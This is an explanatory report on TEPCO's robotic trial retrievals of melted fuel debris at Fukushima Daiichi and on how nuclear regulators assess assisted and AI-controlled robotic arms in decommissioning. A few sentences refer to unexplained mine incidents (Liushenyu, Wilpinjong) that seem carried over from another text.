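After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan melted down. AFP's *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026) reports that about 880 tonnes of debris remain, a mixture of fuel and the reactor parts it melted. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has used a remotely operated device to take two fragments from the Unit 2 reactor, one in November 2024 and one in April 2025. Together they weigh about 0.88 grams, roughly a billionth of the total. On 2 October 2026 TEPCO began sending in a much larger robotic arm, which has not yet collected any debris.

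TEPCO wanted the fragments so that it could design machines for full-scale removal. Nakagawa, a TEPCO manager, said in *はいろみち 第48号*, an issue of the company's decommissioning magazine, that engineers without a sample had to design conservatively. *Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval at Unit 2 Reactor Building* (2025), from the industry ministry (METI), reports that the first fragment has many small voids that make it likely to break apart, which matters to anyone designing a tool to grip or cut it.

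TEPCO could track each worker's radiation dose remotely, whereas the records at Liushenyu left out half the people underground. TEPCO still had to halt the first trial retrieval because nobody had checked the order of five pipes.

### Where people can and cannot work

The debris TEPCO wanted lies at the bottom of the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor, and is reached through an opening called the X-6 penetration, which workers once used to move control-rod equipment. TEPCO's submission to the nuclear regulator, *２号機テレスコピック式試験的取り出し装置に係る審査上の主な論点への回答について* (2024), puts the radiation inside the opening at about 6 grays an hour. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and four or five grays received at once kill about half of people without treatment. A person in the opening could receive that dose in under an hour. Elsewhere in Unit 2, a probe recorded between 15 and 70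 grays an hour, according to TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026).

Outside the vessel, where workers assemble the equipment, TEPCO planned for about 5 millisieverts an hour. For this kind of radiation, a millisievert is about a thousandth of a gray, so the level is about 1,200 times lower than in the opening. At that rate, a worker would receive 2.5 millisieverts in half an hour, about as much as most people get from natural sources in a year.

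Each person could work for only 15 to 30 minutes a day. Even in midsummer, workers wore full-face masks, three pairs of gloves and waterproofs over their protective suits. They could barely see one another's faces and repeated every instruction back, so communication took at least twice as much time and effort as usual. Moving the pipes 20 or 30 metres on a trolley sometimes took more than a day.

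### How the telescopic device works

TEPCO originally planned to use the robotic arm for the first retrieval, but deposits blocked the opening, and TEPCO expected clearing them to take a long time. It switched to a simpler device based on one that had already surveyed the vessel. Nakagawa said TEPCO kept the design simple to get the device ready quickly, which meant people had to do some of the work.

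A sealed metal box, the enclosure, stands outside the vessel. A shielded pipe connects it to the opening, and an isolation valve closes off the vessel when the device is not in use. A remotely controlled motor feeds a long guide pipe from the enclosure through the valve. Workers then connect five push pipes behind it, one at a time, and the motor pushes the assembly further in. Each push pipe is 1.5 metres long, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal attempt halted at Fukushima Daiichi*. Most of the pipes carry detachable strips called racks. Workers have to remove each rack before it reaches the enclosure and refit it when the pipe comes out again.

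Once inside, a telescopic section extends over the debris. The operator lowers the gripper about three metres, like a fishing line. Watching through cameras, the operator then tries to close it on a grain about 5 millimetres across.

The cameras also help to enforce the weight limit. TEPCO had designed the trial around samples of at most 3 grams, and the operator checks the size of a fragment on the screen instead of weighing it. If the fragment were a sphere of pure fuel, its mass would be

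mass = density × π × diameter³ ÷ 6.

A sphere 8 millimetres across with a density of about 11 grams per cubic centimetre weighs 2.9 grams. If the operator picks up anything larger, the plan is to put it back and try again.

### Five pipes in the wrong order

The plan for 27 July 2024 was to carry all five push pipes to the device, where workers would lay them out in order and thread a cable through them. According to TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension* (2024), the crew had moved pipes 2 to 5 when its members approached the dose planned for that day, so they left pipe 1 in another part of the building. Anxious to get out, they told the primary contractor's work manager that all the pipes had arrived. Because of the radiation, he did not go to check.

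On his instructions, the crew began threading the cable the next day. The workers saw only four pipes, assumed that pipe 1 was already attached to the device and threaded the others. When the manager inspected the work, he noticed that a pipe was missing and found it, but he did not read its number and thought it was pipe 2.

The missing pipe was number 1, and the crew put it in fourth place, so the pipes ended up in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 5. Pipe 1 has no holes for attaching a rack. Pipe 2 could have gone fourth without a problem, because pipes 2, 3 and 4 have the same design. Putting the missing pipe fourth reduced exposure, presumably because the crew had to rethread only the last pipe.

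They stayed that way until 22 August, when workers preparing to connect the first pipe noticed that it was the wrong shape, and TEPCO halted the trial. The mistake had not endangered anyone. The Albertan's *A robot resumes mission to retrieve a piece of melted fuel* reports that employees of the prime contractor and its subsidiary had arranged the pipes, and that the industry minister ordered TEPCO's president to investigate.

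TEPCO's staff had confirmed that the cable was in the pipes but not that the pipes were in the right order. They assumed that the crew had done the job as in training. According to Jiji Press's *デブリ取り出し、来週にも再開* (2024), TEPCO learned that the crew had departed from the plan only when it investigated after the halt. Operators in the remote room could not see the numbers on the pipes, and workers standing beside the pipes had difficulty reading them through their masks.

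The training had not prepared the crew for this either. The contractor had rehearsed the threading with the pipes already in the correct order but had not rehearsed carrying them, which it regarded as ordinary preparation. Before the trial, the regulator mainly raised points about the size of the sample, the enclosure's seals, contamination when workers opened the enclosure, and doses. These were sensible priorities for radiation safety, but the regulator left the order of the pipes to the contractor.

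TEPCO gives the lack of a checking process as the main cause. This is correct but incomplete, because the problem began when the dose limit forced the crew to stop halfway through a job and they had no reliable way to hand over the remaining work. Managers had a system to monitor each worker's dose remotely and tell people when to swap places, but no comparable way of knowing which pipe the crew had left behind.

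Checking the five numbers would have involved little radiation exposure. Someone who spent a minute reading them would have received about 0.07 millisieverts at 4 millisieverts an hour, the highest level on TEPCO's map of the route. A photograph sent to the remote room might have avoided even that dose.

TEPCO added clearer markings, wrote the order into its procedures and promised to check such work directly. It also said crews would stop and check the situation whenever a job could not go as planned. This is probably the most valuable measure, because it applies to any interrupted job. Direct checks may expose more people to radiation, so TEPCO should do them by photograph or camera where it can.

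### Two dead cameras

The trial restarted on 10 September, when the tip of the device passed the isolation valve at 7.20 am. A week later, as TEPCO was preparing to grip a fragment, two of the device's four cameras stopped sending proper pictures to the remote operations room. TEPCO's *Status of the Investigation into Camera Malfunctions during the Trial Retrieval* (2024) identifies them as the camera watching the gripper and the one on the end of the arm. The other two were further back. Without the cameras at the tip, the operator could not position the gripper or judge the size of a fragment.

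Engineers tried to find the fault without taking the device apart inside the vessel. The electrical resistance was about the same in all four camera lines, which ruled out a broken cable. When they fed pictures from the working cameras through the failed cameras' video converters, the pictures appeared normally, which ruled out the converters. Extending and retracting the telescopic section to move the cables made no difference. The most likely fault was therefore in the cameras themselves, although TEPCO had not yet established a cause.

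On 25 September TEPCO brought the device back into the enclosure. The cameras looked undamaged. Radiation can leave electric charge trapped in electronics, and the effect sometimes wears off, so there was some hope that the cameras would recover. TEPCO's *Status of investigation into camera malfunctions during trial fuel debris retrieval* (2024) reports that staff left them switched on for three days in the enclosure, where the radiation was lower, but the pictures did not return. The American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* reports that TEPCO then replaced the cameras and tested the system from 16 to 18 October. TEPCO believed that high radiation might have caused the failure.

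The operator at Fukushima knew that the pictures had gone. At Wilpinjong, the excavator was visible on the screen, but the supervisor was busy with another dozer. A missing picture is easier to deal with safely than an unwatched one, provided that the machine can stop and wait. The telescopic device could do this, but it then had to come out for repair, which meant more work for people in the radiation.

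### Less than a gram

TEPCO reopened the route on 28 October and gripped a fragment two days later. The work was slow because the gripper was unsteady on its line. Honda, an engineer at the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, was in the remote operations room and decided each step after consulting the operator and TEPCO's managers. Nakagawa recalled moments when he and the operator looked at each other, unsure what to do.

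Removing the fragment took about another week. According to TEPCO (2024), staff confirmed on 6 November that its dose rate was below the recovery limit of 24 millisieverts an hour at 20 centimetres, and they sealed it in a transport container the next day. The fragment measured about 9 by 7 millimetres and weighed 0.69 grams.

For the second trial, TEPCO moved the gripper to the tip's pivot point to make it steadier and fitted a new camera. Workers also practised checking the order of the pipes. The Independent's *Fukushima robot begins second attempt to retrieve melted nuclear fuel* describes a plan to reach one or two metres closer to the centre of the reactor. The device brought back a smaller fragment, weighing 0.187 grams.

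The second trial took about a week. The first took 77 days from the halt in August to the sealed container in November, and most of that time was spent on the pipes and cameras rather than on handling debris. The second was probably also faster because the crew had done the job once before and TEPCO had improved the device.

### What the work cost in dose

Before the first trial, TEPCO submitted to the regulator estimates of the dose from each manual step. The table groups these estimates for a single retrieval. A person-millisievert, the unit of collective dose, is one millisievert received by one person.

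| Manual work outside the vessel | Minutes | Planned collective dose, person-millisieverts |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a contamination tent behind the enclosure | 30 | 11.4 |
| Removing and refitting racks on the guide pipe | 110 | 41.7 |
| Removing and refitting racks on the push pipes | 160 | 60.7 |
| Connecting and disconnecting the push pipes | 155 | 58.8 |
| Measuring the fragment, clearing dust and opening the enclosure | 55 | 4.3 |
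| Taking out the box with the fragment | 20 | 3.8 |
| Total | 530 | 180.7 |

TEPCO's total for the pipe work leaves out the tent, which the table includes. The estimate assumes that four crews of seven people share the work, and most of them would receive about 7 millisieverts each. A second retrieval by the same crews in the same year would have taken most of them past TEPCO's target of 12 millisieverts, although TEPCO could have brought in more crews.

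More than 95 per cent of the planned dose comes from setting up the tent and handling the pipes and racks. The dose rate 20 centimetres from the first fragment was about 0.2 millisieverts an hour, compared with the 6 that TEPCO had assumed (TEPCO, *2号機燃料デブリ試験的取り出し作業（2回目）の状況について*, 2025). This made the box safer to carry but hardly affected the total dose.

In the plan, pushing the device in accounts for 55 person-millisieverts and pulling it out for 106. On these figures, if the device was fully inserted when its cameras failed, the extra trip in and out would have added about 161 person-millisieverts, not counting any dose from replacing cameras.

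Dismantling the device exposed workers to more radiation than a planned retrieval. TEPCO's *高線量作業における被ばく低減対策について* (2026) puts the dose for removing it at 320 person-millisieverts in the year to March 2026, with an average of 2.4 millisieverts per worker, which implies about 130 workers. Counting only the exposure from the hours when the device was retrieving debris would therefore miss most of the exposure it caused.

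The device added exposure by making a new job possible. Nobody would have entered the vessel without it, so it did not save anyone from the lethal dose inside, and these doses should not be weighed against that one. One planned retrieval and the dismantling come to about 500 person-millisieverts, or half a person-sievert. Radiation planners often assume that each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, which would mean about 0.025 expected deaths, or a one in 40 chance of one death among the workers. This estimate leaves out the original installation, the camera repair and the second retrieval.

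That may be justified if the information makes full-scale removal safer. But any benefit would come later, and perhaps to other workers, so TEPCO cannot yet count it as a reduction in exposure.

### The 22-metre arm

The robotic arm should need fewer people beside it. The International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (IRID) began the project in 2017, according to *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (IRID, 2026). IRID based the arm on technology that Veolia Nuclear Solutions in Britain had developed for maintaining fusion reactors. The arm has 18 axes of movement, is 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes. It arrived at the plant on 7 April 2026.

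Its enclosure also contains a two-armed manipulator, used to change the tools and cameras and to put debris into a container. TEPCO's own operators run both machines from a remote operations centre.

The arm passes through the opening with only about 10 to 20 millimetres to spare. Engineers programmed the arm's movements and tested the programs on full-size copies of the opening and other parts. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) explains that the operator uses a mouse to move the arm through a program while checking the arm's joint angles and speed, the camera images and a virtual model of the arm's surroundings.

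After the camera failure in 2024, TEPCO tested the arm's cameras in radiation and could not confirm that they met the manufacturer's specification. It also could not obtain spares, so it switched the most exposed cameras to a model it had used before. The extra tests delayed the start until the 2026 financial year (METI, 2025). The new cameras met their specification but cannot withstand the full dose planned for the job, so the manipulator will replace them as they wear out. This should spare people that work.

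TEPCO has also shown in tests that it can use the control program and the virtual model to bring the arm back after all its cameras have failed. This is an improvement on the telescopic device, which depends on the cameras at its tip. But the method relies on the model matching the inside of the vessel. If a cut rail or cable has shifted since the last survey, the operator could steer the arm into it.

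The arm's most recent fault was mechanical. During checks in July 2026, the brake on its third joint would not release. A permanent magnet holds this brake on when the power is off, and an electromagnet cancels the pull to let the joint move. This keeps the arm from dropping if the power fails. But if a joint locked while bent inside the vessel, the arm might not fit back through the opening.

Nobody can go in to recover a stuck arm at Fukushima, as somebody could in a mine, so TEPCO's plans for a breakdown include cutting off the tip and, as a last resort, cutting away the arm. TEPCO also intends to straighten the arm whenever leaving it in the vessel, and it monitors the motor currents so that it can withdraw the arm before a joint fails. The arm had passed its tests elsewhere, but the brake failed while the isolation valve was still closed. This was a good reason to repeat the tests at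 the plant. TEPCO concluded that the motor needed replacing.

TEPCO had hoped to begin the survey in the summer. According to Jiji Press' *福島第１原発２号機を調査* (2026), it opened the valve at 10 a.m. on 2 October, moved the arm in about 1.2 metres, washed away deposits with high-pressure water and closed the valve shortly after 1 p.m. The Yomiuri Shimbun (2026) reported four earlier postponements. The arm will clear obstacles and survey the vessel for three or four months. The third attempt to collect debris, probably a few grams, should follow in early 2027.

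### Why people and programs still do the work

TEPCO does not describe using machine learning to control either machine. Motors pushed the telescopic device in, and people assembled it and positioned its gripper. The arm follows programmed movements, while an operator controls the manipulator by hand. TEPCO calls its monitoring of motor currents "predictive management" but describes people watching the measurements for abnormal values, which does not require a trained model.

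That may change. In August 2026, *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026) relayed a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the government and TEPCO planned to form a consortium on AI-controlled robots for the plant by the end of the year. Possible machines include survey drones, robots that collect data and arms that cut and remove pipes. TEPCO plans large-scale debris removal at Unit 3 in the 2037 financial year, so the consortium has about a decade to get the robots working.

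Radiation is an obstacle to a learned system because it damages the cameras the system would probably depend on. Engineers could keep the computer outside the vessel, but the cameras have to go inside. A failing camera may produce pictures unlike any in the training data. Replacing it with a different type of camera can also change the picture. When TEPCO changed the arm's cameras, it had to recheck what its operators could see.

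The inside of the vessel is also poorly known, so the arm has to survey it before collecting anything. *Remote control technology*, a research summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, adds that fog shortens the view inside Unit 1 and that engineers must be able to rescue an arm from an uncertain site. A programmed path has trouble with unknown obstacles too, but an engineer can check each movement against the latest survey. A learned controller might adapt better to an unexpected obstacle, but engineers would find it harder to establish beforehand that it would do so safely.

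TEPCO has also retrieved debris only twice, so a system would have very few real examples to learn from. Even if every attempt had the same independent chance of failure, two successes in two attempts would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78 per cent. Engineers can produce far more examples in simulations and full-size copies, and the arm's three-dimensional survey should make these more realistic. But a copy contains only what its designers thought to include, which was also the problem for the workers who trained with five pipes in the correct order.

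Survey drones therefore seem the best place to start with learned control. TEPCO could probably carry on after losing a drone, but a wrong move by the 4.6-tonne arm could block the opening it needs to reach the debris.

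## Assisted robots in nuclear clean-up and how regulators assess them

Much nuclear clean-up happens in places where people can and do work, unlike the inside of the Fukushima reactor, so a robot can take over exposure that a worker would otherwise receive. But a strong robotic arm can also do damage that a careful person would not, such as breaking the container that keeps radioactive dust away from everyone else. Nobody can fully verify arm software that has learned some of its behaviour from data, so regulators have to decide what would make it acceptable without full verification.

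### Gloves, suits and mechanical arms

A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with a window and long gloves fixed into its wall. A worker reaches into the gloves to handle radioactive material without breathing it in. The worker's hands are still close to the source, and a sharp object can pierce a glove. Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some up to 60 years old, according to AtkinsRéalis' *RrOBO* (2025). They can still contain contaminated pipes, cables and sharp objects.

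For jobs that do not fit in a glovebox, workers put on protective suits and enter the contaminated area. A suit keeps contamination off the skin and out of the lungs but stops little penetrating radiation, so people work in short shifts, as they did at Fukushima.

The oldest alternative is the mechanical manipulator. The operator stands behind a shielding wall and moves a pair of handles, and linkages make an arm on the other side copy the movement. Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Advanced Robotic Manipulations for Nuclear Decommissioning*, reported that most remote handling still relied on these devices. Operators controlled the few robotic arms in use directly, with almost no programmed movement, and most of the arms had no sensors to report their position. Software needs an arm's position to plan its path, so assisted control requires arms with position sensors,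 or cameras that track them, as well as better programs.

An operator behind a shielding wall already receives little radiation, so replacing a mechanical manipulator with a robot may speed up the work but does little to reduce exposure. Robots could reduce exposure much more by replacing glovebox work and entries by workers in protective suits.

### Picking up a bent pipe

Suppose an operator wants to lift a bent pipe, weighing half a kilogram, off the floor of a glovebox with a robotic arm. With assisted control, the job could go like this:

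1. Depth cameras scan the box, and software turns the measurements into a three-dimensional model. The cameras see only the near side of the pipe, so the model of the far side is a guess.
2. Software proposes several ways to grip the pipe. A programmed version searches for opposite surfaces that fit between the gripper's fingers. A learned version uses a neural network, trained on many successful and failed grasps, to score each position.
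3. The operator picks one proposal or rejects them all, perhaps because one end of the pipe looks corroded.
4. A program calculates a path that keeps the whole arm clear of the walls, and shows it on the screen before anything moves.
5. The arm follows the path. Force limits stop it if it meets unexpected resistance, and also cap how hard the gripper squeezes.
6. The operator can stop the arm at any time and finish the job manually.

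Only the second step is likely to use machine learning, though it could use programmed rules instead. Machine learning is attractive because the waste in an old glovebox comes in shapes that no one has written rules for.

The force limit in step five is easy to enforce but hard to choose. A gripper with two fingers holds an object by friction, and each finger must press with at least

gripping force = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient).

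The pipe weighs 4.9 newtons. Each finger must press with about 8 newtons to hold it if it is dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and about 25 if it is oily and the coefficient falls to 0.1. With a limit of 15 newtons per finger, the gripper would hold the dry pipe but drop the oily one. A limit of 30 would let it hold both, but at that force it might crush a corroded tin.

Researchers at the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum describe increasing levels of assistance in *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025). The lowest level restricts the arm to movement along one axis or in one plane. The next is collision avoidance, followed by pre-programmed actions such as fetching a tool. At the highest level, the person and the software pass control back and forth during the task. This is still a research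 problem because the software has to keep recalculating safe movements while a person is also steering. According to the paper, rules in Britain and most other countries often require the operator to be in complete control of a remotely operated tool, so an assisted arm must be able to return to manual control smoothly.

### Feeling a wall that has moved

Mechanical linkages carry some of the force at the arm back to the operator's hands. An electronic control desk does not, unless its designers add haptic feedback, in which motors in the hand controller push back. The force can come from a sensor on the arm. Software can also calculate it from a digital twin, a computer model of the arm and its surroundings that takes in new data from the site. In the simplest version,

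feedback force = stiffness × overlap,

where the overlap is how far the modelled arm has gone into the modelled wall. With a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, pushing 3 millimetres into the wall produces 6 newtons at the operator's hand. This method needs no force sensor in the radiation, and it can warn of a collision early if the designers place the modelled wall slightly in front of the real one.

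However, the operator feels contact with the model, not with the real objects. If a shelf has sagged 20 millimetres towards the arm since the last scan, the arm will hit it while the operator feels nothing. A realistic sense of touch could make this mistake more likely, because it gives the operator less reason to check the cameras.

Old nuclear sites are particularly prone to mismatches between records and actual conditions. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* says that design records are commonly incomplete or out of date, and that the contents of a sealed cell very often differ from what the records suggest. It cites an estimate that preliminary plans and the work actually required can differ by up to 300 per cent. Teams therefore survey the cell before specifying the robot. Their two rules of thumb are to avoid making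 the situation worse and to avoid getting stuck.

Dismantling changes the site, so a survey before the job starts is not enough. Cutting one pipe can make its neighbour drop. Before each planned movement, the system should compare a fresh scan with the site model and stop if they differ by more than a set margin. The arm also needs a force limit that relies on its own motors or sensors, so that the limit still applies when the site model is wrong.

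### Trials, prototypes and plans

Marturi and colleagues studied operators' performance and workload during heavy-duty handling tasks in a laboratory set up to resemble nuclear work. They compared direct teleoperation with semi-autonomous control, in which computer vision guided the arm and a person supervised. Measuring workload as well as performance was sensible, since an operator can work quickly in a short test with an effort that would be hard to sustain over a full shift. But the laboratory work involved no radiation dose that assistance could reduce. To estimate how much any gain would reduce exposure, a site would need to know how many hours of glovebox or suited work the arm replaces.

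LongOps, a British and Japanese project led by the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), spent £12 million over three and a half years on software for long robotic arms. UKAEA's *LongOps Project Report* (2025) names three intended uses: Fukushima Daiichi, the disused Windscale Pile 1 reactor at Sellafield, and the retired JET fusion machine near Oxford. The main product is a digital mock-up in which staff can plan and rehearse an operation, monitor the real one, and store the data for next time. The research also covered haptic training, automatic detection of changes at a site, and ways to compensate for the bending and vibration of a long arm. Most of this work is simulation and control engineering, which does not require a learned controller.

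Nobuhiro Ishii, a manager at TEPCO, writes in the report that the project produced a prototype that plans paths for the arm and lets operators check a procedure in a virtual environment. TEPCO wants to develop it for large-scale debris retrieval. The funders are enthusiastic, but two of the three, TEPCO and Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, are also the intended users, and the safety benefits Ishii describes are still in the future.

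A digital mock-up could reduce exposure by revealing mistakes before anyone goes in, but only mistakes in the steps it includes. TEPCO's training with the five pipes left out the step that later went wrong, and a virtual rehearsal can have the same gap.

In July 2025, AtkinsRéalis announced that a team at Sellafield had fitted a robotic arm to an active glovebox (one in radioactive service) and operated it there. World Nuclear News' *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield* calls this a world first. AtkinsRéalis says the demonstration proved that an arm can be safely retrofitted and can help remove the risk to operators. One demonstration can show that the arm fits and works, but not how much it reduces operators' exposure over the whole clean-up of a glovebox.

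Suppose fitting, maintaining and removing the arm takes four people five hours each, or 20 person-hours, and that this work is as hazardous per hour as working in the gloves. If a box needs 100 person-hours of clean-up by hand and the arm can do all of it, using the arm would save 80 person-hours. A box that needs only 15 would be better cleaned by hand. With hundreds of boxes to clear, how easily an arm can be moved between them may matter more than how well it grasps.

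Sellafield has also used four-legged walking robots for inspection. They carry cameras and other sensors into contaminated areas but do not dismantle anything. UKAEA describes walking robots and drones as a way to collect the data that digital mock-ups need. Their net benefit should be easy to count if the count includes only entries that people would otherwise have made. If workers used to inspect a room once a year and a robot now does it every week, the site avoids one entry and gains 51 inspections each year.

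In a German project at an earlier stage, engineers are developing a remotely operated excavator to recover about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste from Asse II, a former salt mine into which water is leaking. The drums have been underground for decades, so some are probably crushed or corroded, and the excavator's operators will have the same problem as the operator with the bent pipe, on a much larger scale. Any figure for how much the excavator reduces workers' exposure is a forecast until it has recovered some drums.

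*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, finds only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. The benefits it lists for planned systems are mostly financial. It quotes an estimate from the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority that autonomous waste sorting could save more than £400 million and also "remove people from harm", but does not quantify the harm. Before treating any of these systems as a protection for workers, a site should publish the radiation dose to everyone involved, before and after the system's introduction, and the number of planned entries it no longer had to make.

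### Assuming that the learned part will fail

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and companies work through a proposed system before anyone seeks permission to use it. In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive discharges and waste in England, ran what they describe as the first in the nuclear industry. According to their *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund*, one of the two cases was a robotic glovebox for highly radioactive material. The participants considered one version in which a person moves the arms and the AI supplies haptic feedback to prevent collisions, and another in which the AI carries out the whole task and a person supervises remotely.

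The group did not think anyone could yet quantify the AI's reliability. Part of the difficulty is the amount of testing required. By the rule of thumb used for injury-free hours, it would take about 30,000 grasps without a dangerous failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one grasp in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong. The tests would also have to closely resemble the real work, since small changes in lighting, temperature or motor wear can alter how the system performs.

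Retraining a model can invalidate earlier test results. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, explains that new training data can change a model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the data. An engineer who corrects a fault in conventional software can usually show that the rest still works, but one who retrains a model to grip oily pipes has to test it again on dry pipes.

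The sandbox group therefore proposed that, where failure could have serious consequences, a safety assessment should assume that the AI fails. In

chance of harm per task = chance the AI fails × chance the protection then fails,

the first term becomes 1, and the safety of the arm rests entirely on the second. Suppose an arm does 1,000 tasks a year, and its protection fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The assessment would predict one breach in 100 years, however bad the AI was. If the AI in fact went wrong in only one task in 100, the true rate would be one breach in 10,000 years, but the site could not claim credit for that.

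The group's main engineering change for autonomous operation was to replace the ordinary glovebox with a container that could withstand any force from a faulty arm. It also considered a weaker arm, and a conventional system that confirms each movement separately. After a fault, the equipment should enter a safe state and give the operator time to decide what to do. The group wanted the learned algorithm locked, with controls on any later change. It thought a system that kept learning during use would be hard to justify for anything affecting safety.

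In their notes, the participants asked whether the glovebox has a safe state at all. An arm that freezes may be left holding a heavy object over something fragile, and opening the gripper would drop the object. Designers have to answer this question for each stage of the task, much as mine operators have to ask whether it is safe for a machine to stop on a steep, wet ramp when it loses its link.

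In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They say that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. They suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that confidence can depend on the whole design instead of on the AI. They also warn against relying on an operator to catch errors, because an operator who sees a system work well most of the time may stop checking it.

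The three regulators classify AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. Where a failure would be serious, the safeguards needed depend largely on whether someone can check the output before it takes effect. This can vary within one task, as with the bent pipe. An operator has time to examine a proposed grasp on the screen, so that step can rely partly on human checking. Once the pipe starts to slip, the operator cannot approve each adjustment of the fingers, so those adjustments need automatic limits.

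The joint paper also uses a glovebox as an example, but suggests that the risk of the AI damaging the container may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower dose to operators. This reasoning fits British law, which requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable and so lets them weigh one risk against another. But it needs a credible figure for the dose avoided, which is a further reason to measure it. If the container can survive the worst the arm can do, it is safe from the arm even if the dose estimate is wrong.

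Neither document is binding. The joint paper says it contains no requirements or guidance, and the sandbox findings are not a formal regulatory position.

### When the limits remove the benefit

Adelard sets out the main objection to this approach, which is that tight limits are easy to monitor but remove some of the reason for using AI. A site might choose a learned system because it can handle unfamiliar objects, then find that the protective system restricts it to familiar ones.

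Position limits have a similar drawback. Suppose a conventional monitor keeps the gripper away from the walls of a glovebox with a floor measuring 1 metre by 0.6 metres. The monitor must leave enough room for the arm to stop, plus an allowance for map errors. In the table, the monitor is assumed to respond in 0.05 seconds and slow the arm at 2.5 metres per second squared.

| Arm speed near the wall | Map error | Margin needed | Floor the arm can reach |
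|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 metres a second | 20 mm | 45 mm | 77 per cent |
| 0.25 metres a second | 5 mm | 30 mm | 85 per cent |
| 0.05 metres a second | 20 mm | 23 mm | 88 per cent |
| 0.05 metres a second | 5 mm | 8 mm | 96 per cent |

In the first row, the arm cannot reach almost a quarter of the floor, including the corners where debris tends to collect. The limit protects the container, but workers would have to go back to using the gloves to clear those areas by hand.

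The other rows suggest a partial solution, which is to limit the arm's speed near the walls and scan more accurately. Both measures keep the protection conventional and let the arm use most of the floor again. A container that could withstand the arm would need no margin, but the sandbox participants recognised that some controls may suit only new designs. Sellafield's old gloveboxes are retrofits, so the realistic choice for them is probably a weaker arm, although it cannot lift the heaviest items.

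Adelard also gives a better reply, which is to check the AI's plan before carrying it out. Checking whether a proposed path hits a wall is much easier than finding a good way to extract a tangled pipe, and a conventional program can do it on a digital twin. The AI can then be useful even if most of its proposals are wrong. If it proposes 50 grasps and the checker rejects 45, the operator still has five to choose from. The check removes bad proposals without restricting the arm to movements that engineers have already tested.

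This reply is convincing where a conventional program can recognise a safe plan and the twin matches the site. It is less convincing when the task requires contact. To cut a pipe or prise open a box, the arm needs enough force that it could also damage the container, and a simulation may not predict how corroded metal will give way. These jobs still seem to need a stronger container or direct control by a person.

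ONR adds that a site can begin with strict controls and relax them if experience shows that they are unnecessary, provided that the designers have allowed for this. Any case for relaxing a limit should be based on records of how often the protection had to intervene and why, because a year without a breach may only show that the protection was working.

### What a limit does not catch

Force and position limits prevent harm from a robot arm pushing too hard or going to the wrong place, but they do not stop it from bringing together materials that are dangerous together. The sandbox participants noted that a robot might create a criticality risk, meaning that fissile material could be arranged in a way that sustains a chain reaction. This could happen even if every movement were slow, light and well inside the boundary. Preventing it needs a separate control, such as a limit on how much fissile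 material enters the glovebox.

ONR's 2026 sandbox included a waste-sorting system that raises the same issue. A learned vision model picks out particular items, which people now do by eye, and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity. The model's detection performance is about 80 per cent. The developers want to match the existing manual process, which sends no waste to the wrong category.

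Whether the gamma detector can catch the model's errors depends on which items the model picks out. If the model picks out the less radioactive items and the detector checks each one, any that the model misses stay with the more radioactive waste, which is safe but costs money. If the model picks out the more radioactive items, any that it misses stay with the less radioactive waste, and a detector that measures only the selected items would not find them. If the 80 per cent figure is taken as the share of more radioactive items that the model finds, 200 in every 1,000 would be left with the less radioactive waste. The site would then also need to measure the items that the model did not select.

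The protection must also be independent of whatever makes the AI fail. Another system in the 2026 sandbox films drops of radioactive sludge, estimates how runny the sludge is and advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The developers' initial aim is for it to judge at least two drops correctly in every three. If each judgement is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of achieving this is

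3p² − 2p³.

If each drop is judged with an assumed accuracy of 80 per cent and the errors are independent, the majority of three judgements will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But if a dirty lens causes the errors, all three judgements are likely to be wrong together, and repetition adds almost no accuracy. A force limit that relied on the same camera as the grasping software would have the same weakness.

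Guidance since the joint paper has remained general. ONR found no fundamental reason why the systems in its 2026 sandbox would be incompatible with existing regulation, which sets goals and leaves the site operator to show how it meets them. It also sees signs that, with suitable protective designs, operators may be able to show that some applications are adequately safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency was preparing a document on the safety and security implications of AI when ONR published its report in April 2026. The three regulators said in 2024 that agreed standards for AI in the nuclear industry were unlikely in the near future.

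The site operator has to make the case for each system. ONR says the operator may pass some governance work to suppliers but remains legally accountable, and machinery law may add further duties. A supplier may be unwilling to reveal its training data or code, which would leave the operator responsible for a model it cannot inspect. The operator can still test the force limit, measure the container's strength and check the gamma detector against a known source.

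## Rescue robots and unmanned construction machines at disaster sites

Rescuers have about two days to get people out after a building collapses, whereas the operator of a nuclear site can test a robot for months before relying on it. Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues say in *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter with data up to 2006, that mortality peaks after 48 hours. People still trapped by then are unlikely to live long, even if they reach a hospital.

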